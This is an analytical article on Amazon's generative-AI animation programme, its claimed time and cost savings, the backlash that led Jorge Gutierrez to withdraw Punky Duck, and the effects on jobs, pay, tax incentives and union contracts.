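Much of the criticism concerned ideas rather than picture quality. Creative Bloq's headline used the word "mockbuster", meaning a cheap imitation of a hit, in this case *KPop Demon Hunters*, Netflix's 2025 animated film about a girl group that fights demons. The space-travelling K-pop band clearly resembles that group, though a human crew could have made the same choice.

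According to Deadline, a Hollywood trade publication, Cheng also made the bolder claim that AI is past the "uncanny valley". The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed this idea in 1970. He thought people would like a robot more as it became more humanlike, but would suddenly find it creepy when it was almost human. Early computer-animated people often had this effect because their skin looked convincing but their eyes looked dead.

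The three series are a weak test of Cheng's claim. The duck and the cupcake aren't meant to look human, and Diana, a real girl, presumably appears as a cartoon. A better test would be a long close-up of a generated human face during an emotional scene. Amazon needs to pass that test less than most studios do, because Cheng has promised that it will always use human actors.

### How much time AI could save

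At the NATPE conference, Cheng argued for faster production, saying that big-budget live-action series like Prime Video's *Fallout* take 24 months to produce and lose many of their viewers in the meantime, according to Broadcast's *Albert Cheng-led division is paying up to £135,000 per year*.

A faster tool shortens only the part of the schedule in which people use it. If that part is a share p of a schedule of T months, and the tool makes it s times as fast, the new schedule is:

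T × (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose AI affects half the work on a 24-month show and makes that half ten times as fast. The show would still take 13.2 months, because the writing, filming and approvals in the other half would take as long as before. Even if the software did its half instantly, the show would take 12 months. (This assumes that the stages follow one another. In practice they overlap, so the saving could be smaller.)

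Gutierrez compared the two months spent on *Punky Duck* with two years for an ordinary pilot, but his reel was probably much shorter and less finished than a pilot. Amazon hasn't said how many people worked on the reel or whether it had final sound and music.

An earlier film by Amazon's FuzzyPixel team, *Picchu*, could provide a better comparison. It took 23 people in six countries nine months, according to an AWS talk listed by the Blender Conference. That is at most 207 person-months, and probably fewer, because a short rarely needs everyone from beginning to end. A hypothetical team of 20 working for five weeks would use about 23 person-months, a ninth of that maximum. The comparison would be meaningful only if the films were similar in length and finish.

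*Flicker* would be the natural film to compare with *Picchu*, since the same studio made both, but Amazon hasn't said how long *Flicker* took or how many people worked on it. Amazon's comments about the crew's repair work aren't encouraging.

Going from a short to a series is also a bigger step than it looks. Suppose a team makes a three-minute short in five weeks, and the studio then orders 20 episodes of 11 minutes each. At the same rate, the season would take about seven years. If the team spent three of the five weeks designing characters and preparing models that it can reuse, the season would still take nearly three years. Ordinary animation studios have several crews work on different episodes at once to finish sooner. Amazon can do the same, but it would have to pay several crews.

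Amazon claims that Nara makes each production faster than the last. If that's true, the tenth episode should take much less work than the first, and the studio could check this from its own production records without comparing them to a conventional series.

### What the cost estimates imply

The estimates Cheng gave Axios and Masunaga range from half the usual cost to about a fifth of it. The table applies them to a production that would normally cost $100 million. It also includes the savings that Jeff Thomas and Jon Erwin have claimed for *House of David* and related work.

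| Estimate | New cost | Productions for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng, cautious figure | $50 million | 2 |
| Thomas, *House of David* | Under $33–42 million | At least 2.4–3 |
| Erwin, general saving | Under $30 million | More than 3.3 |
| Cheng, optimistic figure | About $20 million | About 5 |

All four estimates come from people with a stake in AI production. A studio that planned for Cheng's optimistic figure and got the cautious one would be $30 million over budget on each production.

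Cheng's promise to keep human writers, actors, directors and heads of department limits how far the cost can fall. The next table uses an invented but plausible breakdown of the $100 million. It assumes AI cuts spending on visual effects by 90 per cent, on crew and sets by half, and on most other items by a third.

| Part of the budget | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, cast, director and producers | $30 million | $30 million |
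| Crew, sets and locations | $30 million | $15 million |
| Visual effects | $25 million | $2.5 million |
| Editing, music, insurance and other costs | $15 million | $10 million |
| Total | $100 million | $57.5 million |

That would be a huge saving, but it would still fall short of even Cheng's cautious figure. Even if everything else were free, the studio would have to pay its writers, cast, director and producers less to get down to $20 million. It could hire less famous actors, or film for fewer days, as Erwin did for *The Old Stories: Moses*. But some of the saving would then come from making a different kind of film, which studios could always do.

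The optimistic figure is easier to believe for animation. A cartoon needs no filming locations, and its actors usually need only a few days in a recording studio, so a much larger share of the budget goes to making the images. Cheng's remark to Axios, however, was about movies in general.

Amazon's spending on films has been rising. In November, Amazon (2026) said it was on track to release 133 films between 2022 and 2026, at a total production cost of $5.22 billion. The average is $39.2 million per film, up from $21.3 million for the 122 films that Amazon and MGM released in the five years before their merger. These figures fit Cheng's complaint that titles have become too expensive, although a studio's average also rises if it chooses to make bigger films. At a fifth of the recent average, a film would cost $7.8 million.

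Amazon presented the higher spending as a benefit to the industry because the money goes to actors, editors, carpenters, camera operators and other workers. AI would have to cut many of those same costs to produce the savings Cheng wants. He answers that Amazon would spend the same total on more productions. The new figures aren't enough to tell whether that is happening, since they cover only films and most of the period was before the AI Studio existed.

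### A fair comparison

The best test would be to have two crews make the same short, one with Nara and one without it. Amazon would need to get several things right:

- **A matched production.** Both crews need the same script, running time and visual style, and similar experience. They should also start with the same designs, because otherwise one crew could benefit from weeks of earlier work.
- **All the costs.** These include computing, fees for outside models, and the time of Amazon's engineers and scientists. Seungbae Bang's work on *Flicker* in his own time was free to the production, but another film would have to pay for it.
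- **Rejected work.** The total should cover clips that the director threw away and any shorts that Amazon decided not to develop. A studio that counts only its successes will make any method look cheap.
- **Equal quality.** Viewers should judge both films without knowing which crew used AI. If they prefer the conventional one, the AI crew should get the time and money to improve its version before anyone compares the costs.

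The comparison would need several pairs of films, because a talented director or an awkward script could easily decide the result of a single pair. Each crew could then work both with and without the software, which would help separate the software's effect from the crew's skill.

The answer could change depending on how engineering costs are counted. Suppose the AI Studio spends $20 million building its tools, and each short then costs $300,000 instead of $1 million. The studio saves $700,000 per short, so it must make 29 shorts to recover its investment. If the tools instead cut the cost of a season of television from $20 million to $8 million, two seasons are enough. These numbers are invented, but they show why Amazon would want to move quickly from shorts to series, and why a saving on one short is little evidence of whether the whole programme pays for itself.

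Amazon doesn't appear to have published any measurements from the beta, such as the hours it saved, the share of generated clips that directors accepted, or survey results from the testers. The evidence consists of Cheng's estimates, a few remarks by the makers, and Amazon's order for the series.

The company probably has some figures. Cheng told Axios in March that the savings in time and money were already going into more programmes, which suggests that someone had tried to measure those savings. The company may have good commercial reasons to keep the figures private, since suppliers and actors' agents could use them in negotiations.

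### The programme after the conference

Gutierrez's withdrawal on 29 May left two of the three series, *Cupcake & Friends* and *Love, Diana Music Hunters*. An Amazon spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company was still excited about the work "moving forward" at the studio and the fund, but didn't name either series. It is unclear how far the two had got by December 2026, or whether they had release dates.

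No recipients of the GenAI Creators' Fund beyond the first three seem to have become public. Amazon may be waiting until any others have something to show, as it apparently did with those three.

There is also no sign that Amazon has opened Nara to other studios. In its account of *Flicker*, which probably dates from September, Amazon says it "is building" a production service. It released a teaser for the film with the account, so the public can see a little of what the AI Studio's methods produce.

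AWS's (2026) preview of its plans for the International Broadcasting Convention in Amsterdam doesn't mention Nara. The trade show expected more than 44,000 visitors in September and would have been an obvious place to offer the platform to customers. Visitors could have AI agents write them a very short drama to perform, with a generated set and costume. AWS also gave Innovative Dreams, Erwin's production company, a slot to speak about combining performance capture, LED walls and generative AI.

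The full list of demonstrations was in a separate guide, not the preview, so Nara may still have appeared. But AWS evidently put more effort into promoting work by its customers and partners, which makes sense for a cloud company that earns money whichever AI tools a studio prefers.

### *Castle Walls* and other AI programmes on Prime Video

The Turkish series *Castle Walls* reached Prime Video on 12 August, 11 weeks after the conference. It is a historical drama about the fortress of Alamut from Ay Yapım's subsidiary AI Yapım. Its launch announcement, carried by TodoTV News (2026), calls it the first fully AI-generated long-form production to open worldwide on a major streaming service, although its two 15-minute episodes total only half an hour.

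"Fully" is also an exaggeration, because people wrote the script, drew the characters and places by hand before the AI work began, and recorded the voices in every language.

*Castle Walls* almost certainly didn't use Amazon's tools. AI Yapım says it made the series with its own storyboard system and its own video model, AYDNA. It doesn't name the "more advanced" tools it added for the second episode, but Nara is closed to companies outside the fund. Prime Video seems only to have distributed the series.

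AI Yapım says it trained AYDNA only on Ay Yapım's licensed catalogue. As with Amazon's own models, fine-tuning an existing model seems more likely than training one from scratch. If so, some of the original training data would have come from elsewhere.

The series only weakly supports the idea that AI makes television quickly. Artists built the first episode shot by shot with inpainting, in which a model fills in selected parts of a picture, but had newer tools by the second. GamesBeat's *Amazon draws on Assassin’s Creed lore* puts the two episodes roughly two years apart in AI development and says the gap is visible. A longer series made over several years would have similar gaps unless the producers kept using old tools or remade the early episodes.

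According to Barmack, Amazon has also acquired an AI-generated film spun off from Ay Yapım's crime series *Çukur* from that company. Such purchases could give Prime Video the cheaper programmes Cheng wants without using Nara. Amazon can also compare the price it paid Ay Yapım with what it spends on a finished minute of *Cupcake & Friends*.

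## Jobs, the artists' backlash and the loss of Punky Duck

Amazon lost its best-known creator, Jorge Gutierrez, two days after presenting him, because of an online backlash. Many of his critics feared that artists would lose their jobs to the tools, while Albert Cheng argues that the tools will create more jobs.

### From the stage to the withdrawal

On stage on 27 May, Gutierrez praised the tools' speed above all. "It's like you have sex and then someone hands you the baby," he said, according to *Amazon greenlights AI-generated shows for children*. He also called working this fast the most "punk rock thing you can do right now", as quoted in Landymore's *AI Filmmaker Compares His Tech to Something That Gets Worse*.

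The criticism began the same day. Graphika's *Reactionary Fandoms Post Outrage at Amazon MGM Studios’ AI-Assisted Animation Program* (2026) traces it across seven social media platforms, where animation fans accused Gutierrez of betraying artists. Someone edited his Wikipedia page to call him a "sellout", which he said he found funny. He left comments open on his own posts so people could vent, but warned that he would report any death threats. Landymore, writing before the withdrawal, saw no threats, only many disappointed fans. Gizmodo (2026) later reported death threats against Gutierrez's family.

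Guillermo del Toro, who had produced Gutierrez's film *The Book of Life*, spent 28 May posting in support of animation "made by humans for humans". He didn't mention Gutierrez, but Kotaku (2026) took the posts as a rebuke.

Gutierrez announced the next day that he was leaving the programme and would not make *Punky Duck*. He apologised to the people he had upset and promised to do better but, as Lang noted, didn't say what had changed his mind. His other posts suggest two reasons. In one, which Tangermann quotes in *Amazon’s AI-Generated Animated Series Canceled After Relentless Derision*, he wrote that "the racist stuff and the attack on my kid were too much". In another, he said he was learning from his critics and understood their concern about AI in animation. The abuse is the more direct explanation, but the criticism may have persuaded him too.

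An Amazon spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company respected his decision and his talent. The quoted statement didn't address the critics' objections.

### Quality

Landymore pointed out that a still from *Punky Duck* was full of nonsense lettering, including a concert poster for "Satorsay". This is a small problem for a series because an artist can repaint a poster in minutes. That the still became public with these errors is more worrying, because a studio has plenty of time to choose and check its publicity stills, but much less time for each of the thousands of frames in an episode.

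Landymore also objected more broadly that art is inseparable from the labour of making it. On this view, a tool that removes the labour also removes the artist's chances to make choices. Gutierrez's joke about the baby invited this criticism because it implies that the artist can skip the difficult part.

But the joke doesn't fit what other crews have said. The artists on *Flicker* spent more and more of their time on repairs, and Google's team animated *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* before AI models added the finished look. Connie He, who made that film, said the process had probably cost more than traditional animation, according to TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up*. The objection applies much more strongly to work where people accept whatever the model gives them. Too little of *Punky Duck* is public to tell how much Gutierrez corrected.

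### Training data and consent

Billy West, who voices Fry in the animated series *Futurama*, compared AI tools to a blender containing the work of millions of artists. He called Gutierrez "a soul stealer, a grave robber of sorts" for using them, Tangermann reported.

Amazon trained some of Nara's models on films and series it owns, which partly answers the objection to training on other people's work. But Nara also uses outside models, and the courts are still deciding whether several developers had the right to train on films and pictures they didn't own.

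Artists who worked on a film may not want it to be used as training data, even if a studio owns it. *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms* reports that animators can't prevent this under their union's current contract with the major studios. A studio could therefore train a model on an animator's drawings, then use the model for work that the studio would once have paid the animator to do.

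Loryn Brantz's complaint about *Cupcake & Friends* also concerns consent, but for the use of a character rather than training data. She said BuzzFeed had repeatedly assured her that it would do nothing with the cupcake without her input, but had given her no legal way to enforce that promise. She called the series "an assault on artists everywhere" and urged people to boycott BuzzFeed and all AI-made animation.

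### Lost work

Some fans objected that AI was already changing jobs, from storyboarding to production design, according to *Jorge Gutierrez faces backlash over use of AI in ‘Punky Duck’*. The Animation Guild, a union representing about 5,000 people in the field, doesn't seem to have commented publicly on Amazon's three series, but it expressed deep concern about jobs during contract talks in 2024, Screen Daily reported.

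A study that the Guild helped to commission that year estimated that AI would disrupt about 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years. The estimate relied on a survey of 300 people in senior positions, so it reflects what employers expected rather than a count of jobs already lost.

The speed that Gutierrez praised is part of the problem for the people he would normally hire. They get fewer paid weeks from a pilot that takes two months instead of two years, even though he used to spend some of that time waiting for executives. They would need many more pilots to make up the difference.

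### Cheng's argument that AI creates jobs

Cheng told Masunaga, before Gutierrez withdrew, that crews may be smaller but Amazon will make more productions in less time. He said jobs will come up more often, so "your job totals are actually going to be bigger". He also expects AI to create new kinds of work and to make experienced people more valuable.

This depends partly on what counts as a job. Suppose a studio employs 200 people for ten months to make one series. With AI, it makes five series and employs 100 people for four months on each. The number of jobs rises from 200 to 500, but the amount of paid work stays at 2,000 person-months. A freelancer now has to find three jobs to fill a year, and may be unpaid between them. Hollywood's union health plans generally require a minimum amount of work or earnings, so people with long gaps between jobs can also lose their insurance.

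Jon Erwin made a similar argument at the conference. His answer to people in Los Angeles who fear for their jobs was "What jobs?" He believes AI can bring productions back to the city and allow projects that no studio would otherwise have approved. TheWrap reported that *The Old Stories: Moses* employs 600 people there. The number is hard to interpret because the shoot lasted a week with a crew of 100, and Erwin had given the same total in February for the first season of *House of David*. Even if it is right, it doesn't show how long each person worked, and 600 people working for four weeks would do less paid work than 100 people working for six months.

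### What happens to total pay

Total pay is a better test than the number of jobs:

total pay = total spending × labour's share of spending

Workers' total pay depends on how much a studio spends and what share goes to labour, not on how many productions it makes. If a studio spends $100 million and 60 per cent goes to labour, its workers earn $60 million. If AI cuts labour's share to 40 per cent, they earn $40 million, whether the studio makes one production for $100 million or five for $20 million each. The $20 million difference would go to things such as computing and fees for AI models, and in Amazon's case some of it would go to AWS.

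| | Total spending | Labour's share | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 million | 60% | $60 million |
| Same spending, lower share | $100 million | 40% | $40 million |
| Same spending, same share | $100 million | 60% | $60 million |
| More spending, lower share | $150 million | 40% | $60 million |
| More spending, same share | $150 million | 60% | $90 million |

Cheng told Axios that Amazon is putting its savings into more programmes. That is better for workers than a smaller budget, but if total spending stays the same, total pay still falls when labour's share of it falls. If that share fell from 60 to 40 per cent, Amazon would have to spend 50 per cent more than before to keep total pay the same. Without that increase, the number of jobs could stay the same, but only at lower pay. If $60 million pays 600 people $100,000 each, $40 million pays them about $67,000 each.

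Cheaper series might increase spending by attracting enough subscribers and advertising to justify a larger budget, or by allowing small companies to make programmes they couldn't afford before. But if Prime Video takes its extra viewers from a rival, and the rival then cuts its own budget, the industry as a whole loses some of that gain.

Labour's share might also hold steady, because Cheng has promised to keep human writers, actors, directors and heads of department. In the hypothetical budget used earlier to test his cost estimates, AI cut the cost of a production from $100 million to $57.5 million. A studio that still spent $100 million could make about 1.7 such productions. Its spending on writers, cast, directors and producers would rise from $30 million to about $52 million, while spending on visual effects would fall from $25 million to about $4 million.

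In that case Cheng could be right about the total while the artists who criticised Gutierrez were right about their own jobs. The shift could be larger in animation, where more of the budget pays people to make the pictures.

### Amazon's own layoffs

Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and about 16,000 in January 2026, including some at Prime Video. The beta can't have caused these cuts, because it didn't open until March. They also affected corporate staff, whereas film crews are mostly freelancers.

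Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the October cuts were about company culture and not mainly about AI, at least for the moment. But in June 2025 he had told employees that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. The layoffs may help explain why artists are slow to believe Amazon's promises of more jobs, though they are not evidence about the future of animation.

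### Tax incentives for AI-assisted work

At the May conference, Cheng urged the audience to campaign for "AI assisted tax incentives", according to Creative Tech Orbit. He argued that existing incentives favour large productions and that smaller crews should qualify too. He told Masunaga that an AI-assisted production can stay on a soundstage, so Amazon wouldn't need to go to London to film it. He said the company had been talking to "a number of bodies" about the idea, but didn't name them.

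California more than doubled its film and television tax credit in 2025, to $750 million a year, and opened it to animation. The credit repays a company part of what it spends in the state, including the wages of most of the crew. Because one purpose is to create jobs, the state ranks applicants partly by the wages they will pay for each dollar of credit. A production that spends heavily on computing could rank low.

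Suppose the state pays 35 per cent of $100 million in spending. If $60 million of that is wages, each dollar of wages costs taxpayers about 58 cents. If $20 million then moves from wages to computing and AI fees, the cost rises to about 88 cents. Excluding those fees from the subsidy would lower it to 70 cents, still more than the original 58. If the state included them, part of the subsidy would go to cloud companies such as AWS, so Amazon has an interest in how legislators write the rules.

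A new incentive might well bring work to Los Angeles, but some of that work would move from London or another city. It might also be a poor deal for taxpayers. Duke University's *AI & the Film Industry* reports that many states have commissioned studies of their film incentives, and that these studies found a negative return. Georgia, one of the most successful states at attracting productions, has lost some work since 2022 because filming abroad became cheaper.

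The Animation Guild wants nearly the opposite of Cheng's proposal. After the 2024 contract vote, its business representative, Steve Kaplan, said the union would campaign for tax incentives for human-made work, according to TheWrap's *Animation Guild Ratifies New Contract With Studios and Streamers*.

### What the union contracts require

A union contract generally applies to a production only if the company that employs the workers has signed it. Amazon doesn't appear to have said which contracts, if any, cover *Cupcake & Friends* and *Love, Diana Music Hunters*. Coverage may depend on whether Amazon, its partners or an outside animation studio hires the crew.

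The Writers Guild's main contract is more relevant to Amazon's live-action plans than to its children's cartoons, whose writers often work under Animation Guild contracts or without a union. Under the terms that ended the 2023 strike, a studio can't treat AI as a writer or force a writer to use it, and must tell writers if material it gives them came from AI. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains that the Directors Guild's 2023 agreement reserves directors' duties for people and requires studios to consult directors before using generative AI for creative elements.

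Masunaga reported that the 2026 contracts of the Writers Guild and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, added more AI rules, but she didn't describe them. Since the new rules were additions, the 2023 protections for writers probably still apply.

A separate SAG-AFTRA agreement, which ran until 30 June 2026, covered voice actors in television cartoons during the beta. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Summary of the Tentative 2023 Television Animation Agreement* (2024), a producer who replaces a voice actor with a synthetic voice must notify the union and bargain over payment. The producer also needs an actor's consent to use that actor's name in a request for a synthetic voice.

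SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025) adds that only humans count as voice actors, and that the agreement protects a digital copy of a performance even if it doesn't sound like the actor's natural voice. This is important in cartoons, where an actor may use a very different voice to play an animal. If a studio uses software to translate a performance, the actor can also earn residuals, or repeat payments, from the foreign version. Amazon had planned for its workspace to help with translation, so this rule could affect its costs. Later recordings for the two remaining series would come under whatever replaced the agreement.

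The Animation Guild's contract covers the artists whose work Nara is most likely to change. According to Sarto's *The Animation Guild Approves New AMPTP Contract*, it requires studios to give written notice of AI use and lets artists consult the production team about alternatives. But artists can't refuse to use the tools, and studios that give notice don't have to keep the same number of people. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that three members of the union's negotiating committee opposed the deal over its AI terms. Members approved the contract with 76.1 per cent of the vote. It expires in 2027, when the Guild can try to negotiate stronger terms.
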